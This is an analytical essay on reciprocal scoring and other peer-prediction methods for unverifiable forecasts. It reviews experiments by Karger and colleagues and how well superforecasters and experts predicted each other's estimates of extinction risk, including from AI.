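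Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain who were divided over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit to give three reasons for each side. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation, a reason written for the side the writer didn't hold, passed if people who held that view rated it at least as highly as the average rating for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point. The table gives the ratings from people who held each view.

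| View | Genuine reasons | Reasons written by opponents | Opponents' reasons that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| For remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

Opponents' reasons scored lower on average in every row, as in 1972, but often only slightly. The pass rates are hard to interpret on their own because many genuine reasons must also have fallen below the average.

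Editing also gave the imitations some help. Brand and colleagues put the reasons into the first person and removed insults before showing them to raters. One writer had called opponents of the vaccines idiots for thinking the shots would make them magnetic. After editing, this became a plain statement by someone who thought so. The writer had reported something that opponents might say, but had hardly shown any grasp of why they might believe it.

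Brand and colleagues describe the test as one of mimicry, which they think is necessary but perhaps not sufficient for productive disagreement. They found that people who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether the ability to mimic opponents or the better opinion of them came first.

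Their results are less encouraging about whether more effort produces more understanding. They had predicted that people who often researched the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, would be more likely to pass, and found no evidence of either. But these habits were self-reported, and the experiment paid everyone for their time, whether or not they passed. Someone who reads a lot about veganism may read mostly what her own side writes. A prize for predicting the other side would at least give her a reason to read what the other side writes.

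If predicting opponents depends on understanding them, the rationales of people who do it well should include the other side's reasons, in a form the other side would accept, and how much weight the other side gives them. The tournament's shared team pages left only some room for this, because their reasons for higher and lower figures were ones the team itself found plausible. In the second stage, knowing an argument that convinced most superforecasters would have helped a team of experts predict the superforecasters' median, but if the experts found the argument absurd, it had no obvious place on their page.

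## The case that it rewards guessing what others think

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the sceptic's worry in his 1936 book *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, using the example of newspaper competitions. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win has to guess what the other readers expect the average choice to be, rather than pick the faces that she or most people find prettiest, because the others are also trying to win.

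Writing about the stock market, Keynes used *enterprise* for forecasting what an asset will earn over its life, and *speculation* for forecasting the psychology of the market. Reciprocal scoring rewards speculation, and its designers hope that enterprise is the best way to speculate. Keynes acknowledged that it makes a vast difference whether serious long-term investors have more influence than speculators. He doubted that they usually would, because their work is harder and most people think them rash.

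### What paying for agreement brings out

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied games in which two people answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are to each other. In one such game, both players see a picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" rather than "woodcock", because her partner may not know the species.

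Waggoner and Chen proved that these games have an equilibrium in which players answer from *common knowledge*, meaning what both know, what both know the other knows, and so on. They also proved that no payment scheme can guarantee that players reveal more than this unless the organiser assumes something about what they know.

Private knowledge can get lost when forecasters are scored on predicting each other's answers. Suppose Maya and Tom both start from a 10% chance of some disaster. Each runs a private test that gives an alarm 80% of the time if the disaster is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Maya's test gives an alarm, so she raises her estimate to 31%. She thinks there is a 38% chance that Tom's test also gave an alarm. If he is honest, he will say 31% after an alarm and 3% without one, so on average she expects him to say 13.5%. That is her best answer if the organisers score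 her on the squared gap between her answer and his. But if Tom reasons the same way about her, her best answer drops to 10.6%, and further rounds of this reasoning bring it down towards 10%, her estimate before the test.

With other kinds of question, second-guessing can produce a worse result. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players must name the likelier of two outcomes. One outcome happens 60% of the time, but the players end up always naming the other, even when both know that answer is wrong.

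The designers of reciprocal scoring can reply that these results concern what a scheme can guarantee for any players. In their effort model, forecasters have no shared starting view to report instead of their honest forecasts, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) also notes that paying for agreement can draw out honest answers when most of the crowd has the correct one. But nobody can check whether most of the crowd is right about extinction by 2100.

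Karger later co-wrote *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), which shows that paying people simply for agreeing gives them a reason to hedge towards what everyone already believed. The paper proposes scoring people against someone much better informed. If Tom had seen enough independent tests to be almost certain of the answer, Maya would expect a 31% chance that he says nearly 100% and a 69% chance that he says nearly 0%. On average she would expect him to say 31%, so she could report her own belief. But nobody has evidence that strong about extinction by 2100.

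Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls agreement games "disguised guessing games" but says that people who wrongly assume most others share their opinion will still report it honestly, because they expect it to match other people's answers.

### Facts that only one side has

Karger and colleagues addressed the problem of private information by using large teams, since if each of 50 opponents had a 10% chance of finding the same fact, at least one would almost certainly find it.

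That calculation assumes the 50 chances are independent, but people tend to miss an article in an obscure language for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody on the other team reads the language, and that otherwise each member has a 20% chance of finding the article. Each person's chance is still 10% on average, but the chance that they all miss it rises from 0.5% to 50%. Even if someone finds it, the median barely moves unless the finder convinces much of the team.

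Lehmann suspects that reciprocal scoring may discourage experts from sharing knowledge that others lack, since it may never be reflected in the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten compares discouraging secret knowledge to banning insider trading, a ban most people think is good. But stock exchanges ban insider trading to protect other traders, whereas a tournament invites experts partly because they know things others don't.

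### When each side knows how the other leans

In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues write that "the unknowability of priors is critical". A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence. They imagine a team that thinks its opponents are China hawks obsessed with biological war. That team could skip the analysis and submit the forecasts it expects from such people. The plan again relied on the superforecasters' strong records as a safeguard.

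But FRI's participants also had to predict the experts' forecasts, and on AI it wasn't hard to guess that the experts would be more worried than the superforecasters. A participant could have inferred this from public arguments about AI without studying the risk.

The effort model shows what happens if a forecaster in this position submits only one number. Suppose she believes 3% and expects the other group to say 0.4%. She gives the truth a weight of α = 1 and the prize a weight of π = 3. Her best report is

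(1 × 3% + 3 × 0.4%) / (1 + 3) = 1.05%

A superforecaster in the opposite position, who believes 0.4% and expects the experts to say 3%, would report 2.35%. The superforecaster would then give a higher number than the more worried expert. If each allows for the other's adjustment, their reports settle at about 1.9% for the expert and 1.5% for the superforecaster. Readers would think the two nearly agreed, although they still believed 3% and 0.4%. A larger prize would bring the reports even closer together. So when people can guess each other's leanings, a prize meant to encourage effort also makes them appear to agree more than they do.

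FRI avoided this distortion by asking for a participant's own forecast separately, so she can give 3% as her forecast and 0.4% as her prediction of what others think. But only the prediction earns money, so the prize gives her a reason to study the risk only as far as doing so helps her predict others' views.

One defence of the method is that a forecaster can know which way a group leans without knowing its median. Someone who has only heard that superforecasters aren't worried about AI can't tell whether they will say 0.4% or 0.04%, and following their arguments might help her decide. Many questions also had no well-known camps. The first point matters more if the scoring rule heavily penalises a tenfold error in a small probability.

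Contests scored against real outcomes can also reward people for studying their rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then chose the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paying everyone in proportion to their score would have removed the incentive to model competitors. Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers score forecasts against other people's answers, so no change in the size or number of prizes would remove the incentive to guess those answers.

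### Shared bias, laziness and collusion

A forecaster who thinks everyone else is too optimistic about pandemics will earn more by copying their optimism than by correcting it. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters are unlikely to gain by predicting a bias among superforecasters, whose probabilities had matched how often things happened on a wide range of questions. But those questions resolved soon enough to score, so good results on them don't rule out a shared bias about extinction.

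The quality of the group matters because forecasters are rewarded for predicting its answer, whether that answer is good or bad. As Astral Codex Ten points out, if many of the forecasters are weak, the good ones will predict a weak answer and everyone will converge on it. According to Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, the two main challenges for any method of this kind are getting honest answers from people who believe they are in the minority and getting people to make an effort instead of colluding on random or identical answers.

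A payment formula alone is unlikely to solve the second problem. Waggoner and Chen proved that almost every scheme for rewarding unverifiable answers has an equilibrium in which people ignore their evidence completely. Karger and colleagues proposed visible contributions and outside judges, which can show that a participant did some work but not that she used it in her forecast.

Two friends on different teams could cheat by agreeing on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team, watching the discussions for signs of sloppiness, and using more than two teams, with each forecaster scored against the other teams' combined forecasts or against people chosen at random. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this would stop a dedicated cheater. In the 2022 tournament, though, two friends would have gained little, because one person's forecast hardly affects the median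 of 80 or 90.

A whole group could manipulate the scores further by coordinating. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that organisers who don't know what participants believed at the start can't ensure that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. Participants could agree to swap their answers, saying "yes" for "no", and would match just as often. If forecasters agreed to divide all their probabilities by ten, a penalty based on the squared gap would fall by a factor of 100. Strangers using anonymous usernames would find this hard to arrange.

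### Small probabilities

The squared gap also gives almost no reward for care about small risks. The table compares it with *cross-entropy*, which Srinivasan and colleagues use. Cross-entropy applies the logarithmic rule to a prediction as though the median were the event's true chance. The last column gives the loss compared with predicting the median exactly.

| Group's median | Prediction | Squared gap | Cross-entropy loss |
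|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0% | 0.00001 | Infinite |
| 0.38% | 1% | 0.00004 | 0.003 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Suppose FRI deducted $1,000 times the squared gap between a participant's guess and the actual median from that participant's prize. Guessing 60% when the median was 50% would cost $10. Guessing 3% for the superforecasters' median on extinction from AI, which is too high by a factor of eight, would cost only 69 cents. Someone who entered zero without reading the question would lose about one cent, less than someone who thought hard and said 1%. Participants would therefore have little financial reason to study superforecasters' arguments about AI.

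Cross-entropy penalizes the eightfold error nearly as much as the ten-point miss, and it makes entering zero unsafe for anyone. The logarithmic scoring that the plan prefers would therefore largely answer this objection if FRI applied it to predictions of other people, but it is unclear whether FRI did.

Karger and colleagues (2021) suggest a different formula, with a prize *inversely* proportional to the squared distance from the other team's median. Taken literally, this formula has the opposite fault, because the prize grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Most of the money would go to questions with tiny probabilities, where even careless guesses land close to the median.

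### Paying for a number and not for the text

A better distance measure still wouldn't directly reward reasoning. The participant who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% explains that figure in her rationale, but she never has to explain her prediction that the superforecasters will say 0.4%.

Keeping the prediction separate from the rationale partly answers the objection about private information. A forecaster who knows something that the superforecasters don't should leave it out of her prediction of their median, but she can still put it in her rationale, where her teammates can use it. Reciprocal scoring doesn't reward her for sharing it, though. The reward would have to come from the bonus for persuasive rationales, and the judges of that bonus would have to recognise the information's value.

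### Other ways to pay without an outcome

Economists and computer scientists have proposed many alternatives. Lehmann reviews more than 25 and finds that the evidence they work is sparse and generally weak, partly because the methods are hard to explain to participants.

The best known is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Participants give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of participants say that the risk of extinction from AI is above 1%, but the average prediction was that only 30% would. Everyone who said "above 1%" gains, even though they are in the minority. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view will then expect it to be more common than the rest of the crowd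 predicts, so she expects to score best by answering honestly.

The truth serum therefore rewards participants for their own answers, which reciprocal scoring in its 2022 form did not. But it needs a fixed list of possible answers, so FRI would have had to sort probabilities into bands. It also needs a large group and assumes that participants share the same prior, and participants can still collude.

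*Proxy scoring*, which Jens Witkowski and co-authors proposed in 2017, is simpler. Organisers score each forecast with an ordinary proper scoring rule, but replace the outcome with a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the average. Lehmann regards reciprocal scoring as a variation on this. Proxy scoring works for a forecaster who thinks the crowd knows more than she does and has no idea which way its forecast will differ from hers. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 3% and expects the average to be 1.5% does best to report 1.5%, so proxy scoring doesn't solve the problem of known leanings. It may do better with small risks. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors in which proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

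Kong and Schoenebeck would pay people for how much their answers reveal about someone else's, whether or not the answers match. Someone who gives the same answer to every question would earn nothing, because her answers reveal nothing about anyone else's. Someone who reliably says "high" when her peer says "low" can earn as much as someone who always agrees. Organisers usually need many similar questions to measure such a pattern, and there are few possible causes of human extinction to ask about.

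Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market to supply the better-informed forecaster that their remedy requires. People forecast in turn, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The last forecast stands in for the outcome, and each person earns money according to how much she improved on the forecast before hers. The last few people receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them. A forecaster with private information has a reason to use it, since the last person will have seen how it changed her forecast.

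Their proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and is fully rational, so that people with the same evidence would reach the same probability. But after four months of discussion, the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were still far apart.

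## Experiments on effort, accuracy and honest reporting

The arguments so far concern what a forecaster who wants to win would do. When Karger and colleagues introduced reciprocal scoring in 2021, they also reported two studies of what people did. The first was a randomised experiment on questions that resolved within weeks, so they could check the forecasts against events. In the second, they asked experienced forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies, and most of those answers can never be checked.

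### Matching superforecasters or matching the truth

On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,479 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, forecast ten quantities for 30 June. These included the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney, the number of earthquakes in the world and new COVID-19 cases in India. Participants gave five figures for each quantity. They thought the quantity had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest figure and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. Karger and colleagues had registered their design and analysis in advance. For each question, they gave participants a link to past data and allowed up to five minutes of research. They then dropped 195 people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284.

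They had randomly divided these people into three groups, each with five $100 prizes. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

| Group | People | Basis for the prizes | Median error | Median minutes | Median sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | A lottery | −0.34 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Brier | 423 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41.5 | 1.5 |
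| Reciprocal | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 43.8 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcomes | −0.87 | 134.5 | 2.0 |

The error is the squared gap between a person's middle figure and the outcome, rescaled so that the control group's average is zero. Lower values are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters pull its average up.

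People in the reciprocal group could win only by matching others, but they did about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40), who could win only by being right, and clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001). This is the best evidence that reciprocal scoring can work as its designers hope. A smaller pilot a year earlier had also found no significant difference between the two kinds of scoring.

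The group medians suggest that the reciprocal group just forecast the events. There is no sign that it had a special way of guessing what superforecasters would say. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was, though the differences are mostly small. For new cases in New York, for example, the median forecast was 165 among superforecasters, 217 in the Brier group and 243 in the reciprocal group.

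The experiment doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, though. If we compare averages instead of medians, the Brier group beat the control group by 0.18 and the reciprocal group beat it by 0.12. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.06 between groups of this size, so reciprocal scoring may provide a third less benefit than ordinary scoring, or the same benefit.

### Narrow ranges and a few extra minutes

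Karger and colleagues also measured accuracy using all five figures for each question, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). Some of this gap may come from the measure, which adds up the squared distances of all five figures from the outcome. In their example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for New York and the temperature turns out to be 75. Her total is 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 + 625 = 1,125. Someone who entered 80 five times would total only 125, despite claiming to be certain and being wrong.

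The measure therefore favours narrow ranges, and the Brier group gave narrower ranges than the reciprocal group on eight questions and equally wide ranges on the other two. For new cases in India, the Brier group's lowest and highest median figures were about 84,000 apart, compared with 132,000 for the reciprocal group. The Brier group may have been more confident without being better informed.

The evidence on effort is limited. The median participant in the reciprocal group spent about seven minutes longer on the survey than the control group's median participant. The typical number of sources was also higher in the reciprocal group, but the averages were almost the same, at 1.74 per question against 1.64. Karger and colleagues found no significant difference in time or sources between the reciprocal and Brier groups, but they report no such test against the control group.

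Participants also had little room to put in more effort. Ten questions at five minutes each come to 50 minutes, and the reciprocal group's median was already 44 minutes. The prize was the same size throughout, so the experiment can't test the claim that a larger prize produces more work. The incentive was also small, since with five winners among 428 people, the average participant could expect to win a little over a dollar.

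### What the instructions told people

The theory is that forecasters will work out for themselves that accuracy is the best way to match other careful forecasters. But in the experiment, Karger and colleagues told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that they would therefore have the best chance of winning by being as accurate as possible.

Advice like this can change people's answers whatever the scoring rule. Lehmann reviews studies in which researchers assured participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the scoring worked, and concludes that the assurance itself makes answers more accurate. In one study, Weaver and Prelec asked people what share of their earnings they would give to charity. People who had to give the money away gave 44%. Those answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if the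 researchers had told them that truthful answers paid best. Some of the reciprocal group's accuracy could therefore come from the advice rather than the prize.

Karger and colleagues gave the control group different advice, asking its members to answer as if they were talking with friends and telling them that nobody would contact them about their accuracy. The control group's worse results may therefore partly reflect being invited to answer casually.

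Participants in the reciprocal group predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, rather than those of a similar group that was predicting theirs. Lehmann points out that this makes the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring. An ordinary participant can reasonably assume that a superforecaster knows more than she does and has no particular bias about the price of oil, and these conditions suit proxy scoring. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might behave differently and be better at colluding.

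The result is a little more impressive because the reciprocal group had some reason to think it was in a contest like Keynes's beauty contest, in which everyone is guessing about everyone else. The instructions stated that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, although according to the paper's methods section they competed on accuracy. The reciprocal group still did about as well as the Brier group.

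Participants entered their forecasts on sliders and wrote no explanations. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about rationales.

### Two teams on COVID-19 policy

Karger and colleagues ran their other study in summer 2020, with two teams of about a dozen people each. All were superforecasters or had done very well in similar tournaments. Over two weeks, they forecast how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then forecast the 2020 total again for each of 13 policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. Eleven were single measures, such as a mask mandate or a $20 billion prize for a vaccine, and two were bundles of three.

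The assumption of immediate adoption matters. If you ask people how many will die if the government mandates masks, they may give a high number because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster could then seem to think that masks increase deaths. If she instead assumes that the policy starts today and nothing else changes, the difference between her forecasts with and without the policy is her estimate of its effect.

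Forecasters worked alone for the first four days. After that, they could discuss the questions with their own team and see its median, but the two teams had no contact with each other. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the average squared difference between her figures and the other team's medians.

The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings for 2020 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They agreed less about what the policies would do if the epidemic turned out milder than expected (0.60) or worse (0.74). Some of the agreement follows from logic, since a bundle should save more lives than any of its parts, and banning gatherings of more than ten people should save more than banning those of more than 50. But logic settles only seven of the 78 possible comparisons between policies.

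The cause of the agreement is less clear. The teams didn't communicate, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news. There were also no comparison teams working without reciprocal scoring, and such teams might have agreed just as closely.

The forecasts do show some signs of thought. The forecasters expected a three-week stay-at-home order alone to save 27,500 lives in 2020, a mask mandate alone 20,750, and free masks for everyone alone 16,500. These add up to 64,750, but they expected the three policies together to save only 48,000. This is sensible, since people who stay at home need masks less.

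Karger and colleagues also compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European areas found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. However, they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than most of the orders American authorities issued. This is reasonable, but differences in definition also weaken the comparisons in which the ranking matched later research.

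### Agreement without accuracy

Unlike the policy forecasts, the forecasts of total deaths could be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. The median was far too low, but the reported total was within the forecasters' range, since they gave a 5% chance to more than 450,000 deaths. They did worse on 2021. Their median was about 110,000 and they gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by 29 September.

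Two bad years of one pandemic are weak evidence about anyone's general skill, but they help quantify what happens when both teams make the same mistake. If the other team's median for 2020 was 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have lost money, while one who predicted 280,000 would have earned the full bonus.

### Reporting something other than a belief

In an anonymous survey after this tournament, Karger and colleagues asked the forecasters whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they always had and 7 said they sometimes hadn't. The table gives the reasons for not reporting their beliefs, and forecasters could evidently choose more than one.

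| Reason | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate | 7 |
| They thought they could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| They thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction | 4 |
| They thought they might have information that the other team lacked | 3 |

Critics of the method would expect the last two reasons, because they concern known leanings and private information. The most common reason has had less attention. A team's median is a useful guide to the other team's median when both teams consist of the same sort of people, and moving towards it is much easier than doing more research. But if several people on a team copy its median, the median contains fewer independent judgments than it seems to.

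The seven said that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. For total deaths in 2020, 15% would be about 42,000 people, nearly as many as the best bundle of policies would have saved. The policy estimates may have been less distorted, because a forecaster who lowered all her figures by the same number of deaths would leave the difference between them unchanged.

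These forecasters had strong records and presumably took some pride in their accuracy, and most said they reported honestly throughout. But more than a third did at least some of the second-guessing that the method's critics describe, even though each team had little reason to expect the other to think differently.

### Other experiments on predicting peers

Court, Gillen and colleagues tested a similar method on films in Australia before reciprocal scoring had its name (*Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues*, 2018). The participants were film school students, according to their 2015 working paper. In a game called Guess of Guesses, they predicted each other's guesses about a film's opening-weekend takings. Court and colleagues conclude that the guesses predicted the real figures well even though the game did not reward accuracy.

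Lehmann is less impressed because, although the students did better than random guessing, they were much more accurate in another game that compared their estimates directly with the films' takings. The two games used different films, so those in Guess of Guesses may have been harder to predict. Lehmann also finds it unclear how much the students knew about how the game rewarded them. Karger and colleagues note that the study had only 167 participants and no control group.

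Researchers have also tested scoring rules on old forecasts. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) applied proxy scoring to data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. Lehmann objects that such tests provide no evidence about incentives. The forecasters in old tournaments were trying to be right about events, and they might have forecast differently if their rewards had depended on each other's forecasts.

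Some of the newer experiments Lehmann reviews do change the incentives. In one by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), participants had to work out which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen. They could learn more by drawing coloured marbles from the chosen box, but had to do an extra unpaid task for each draw. People betting on the right answer did the most extra tasks, followed by people betting on what other participants would say, and then people with no such incentive. More draws led to better answers. This supports the designers' claim that a reward for predicting peers can increase effort, although a reward for being right increased it more.

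Whether people can coordinate also matters. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-authors in which people played a simple game over many rounds and earned more when their reports fitted together in certain ways. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth. A comparison group on fixed pay was more honest. However, players only had to repeat what they had seen, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward encourages effort. Forecasters who each answer a question once, without contact between teams, would find such a strategy much harder to learn.

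The 2025 experiment on unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues is the closest to the subject of extinction. Proxy scoring worked there, which suggests that small probabilities alone don't make peer-based scoring useless, but under proxy scoring people don't have to predict a rival group's forecasts.

### From three weeks to a century

Someone forecasting the temperature in Sydney three weeks ahead should look up past temperatures, whether the goal is to predict the temperature itself or a superforecaster's forecast of it. Participants in the 2021 experiment had such data for every question and no reason to suspect the superforecasters of leaning one way. No similar record exists for extinction by 2100, and a participant may find it easier to learn what the other group thinks than to learn about the risk. The equal performance of the Brier and reciprocal groups therefore tells us little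 about questions without such data.

The COVID-19 tournament is a better comparison because its questions were hard and its forecasters were good. But its longest forecasts ran only to the end of the following year, so the teams' shared error soon became clear. If forecasters shared an error about 2100, they could still receive full marks, and the error could go unnoticed for decades. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but they argue that even this would be worth a great many lives.

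Nobody in either 2021 study had to predict the forecasts of people they knew disagreed with them. Seven forecasters admitted to using their own side's median as a guide to the other side's. That shortcut would have failed between the two camps of 2022, whose median forecasts for extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of about eight.

The tournament asked for participants' own beliefs separately, so participants did not have the financial reason to distort them that forecasters had in 2020. But the extra accuracy in the 2021 experiment appeared in forecasts that could win a prize, and participants' own forecasts about 2100 were not eligible for one. In that respect, these forecasts resemble the control group's answers, although the tournament's participants had already spent months on the subject.

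## How well superforecasters and experts predicted each other

The superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than the experts in 2022, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar, who reports this, warns that this advantage may be social. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the superforecasters as a group were only as accurate overall as the experts in predicting the outcomes of 38 short-run questions.

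Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because experts didn't have the same advantage in predicting other experts. One possible reason is that the expert group was so mixed. A specialist in pathogens may have little idea what climate scientists think about AI. Experts also left the tournament at a higher rate. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison by the AI model Claude of the paper's 2023 and 2025 versions, reports that the 2025 journal article counts 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who finished all four stages. By the end, there were nearly two superforecasters for every expert, so everyone had more chances to find out what superforecasters thought.

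In terms of the ideological Turing test, the superforecasters did better than the experts. They predicted the experts' median about as well as the experts did, while the experts predicted the superforecasters' median less well than the superforecasters did. This result is only relative, since both groups could be equally good at predicting the experts' median and still be far from it.

### Overestimating how worried others are

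Karger and colleagues (2025) report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. These participants' own forecasts were particularly extreme over the long range but not the short range. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted a similar finding from the 2023 report, that the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

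Karger and colleagues connect this to the fact that four months of discussion changed few minds. They find that puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities methodically as evidence comes in. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong.

The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts also fits a simpler explanation that doesn't involve bias. A person who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than it was in 2022 would give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century.

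A later FRI study on AI, which Karger described in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, gives this explanation some support. It brought together 22 people, with one side putting the risk at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement, but they expected the best one they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Karger concludes that the two sides differed in their longer-run expectations and in their general view of how fragile the world is. He also thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, although he says readers should judge that for themselves.

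The long wait until 2100 for feedback is an even weaker explanation for the errors in predicting other people's forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, those who overestimated the superforecasters' median stood to lose money soon, though perhaps too little to matter. If proponents of AI risk misjudged others despite this prompt scoring, their errors must have had another cause.

Participants may have forgotten that others doubted their premises. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction from AI would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median forecast was 0.225% without this assumption and 1% with it. A participant who took AGI for granted could have correctly judged how dangerous superforecasters thought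 it would be, and still predicted a figure more than four times too high.

Agreement on other matters could have misled her too. In the 22-person study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that very powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Knowing this would hardly have helped her predict that the two sides' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 250. Likewise, when FRI asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. Someone who knew that could easily have guessed that superforecasters thought a catastrophe was more likely from AI than from nuclear war, but they thought it was more likely from nuclear war.

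### The most accurate predictors gave the lowest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in its announcement that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. FRI measured this accuracy by reciprocal score and divided superforecasters and experts separately into fifths.

The differences were large. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, gives these estimates from FRI's 2023 report for human extinction from any cause by 2100:

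| | Most accurate fifth | Least accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The superforecasters who were least accurate at predicting others' forecasts gave an estimate about 17 times as high as the most accurate ones did. Among experts, the ratio was 29. The two groups' overall medians, 1% and 6%, differ by a factor of six. A participant's estimate was therefore more closely related to their skill at predicting others than to whether they were an expert or a superforecaster.

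Hadshar gives the medians for AI. The top fifth consisted of 16 superforecasters and five experts.

| AI causes | By | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
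| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The superforecasters and experts who best predicted both groups' medians also disagreed less with each other than the full groups did. Their forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of less than three, compared with about eight for the full groups. This would be expected if people who understand both sides end up agreeing, but it could also result from how they were selected. If people's predictions of others depend partly on their own opinions, selecting those who accurately predicted the same two medians will also select people with similar opinions.

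The pattern held for every cause, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Clancy reports that the third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious connection with asteroids, so a general tendency towards pessimism or optimism probably affected many of the answers. If so, the results for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens partly measure the same trait several times.

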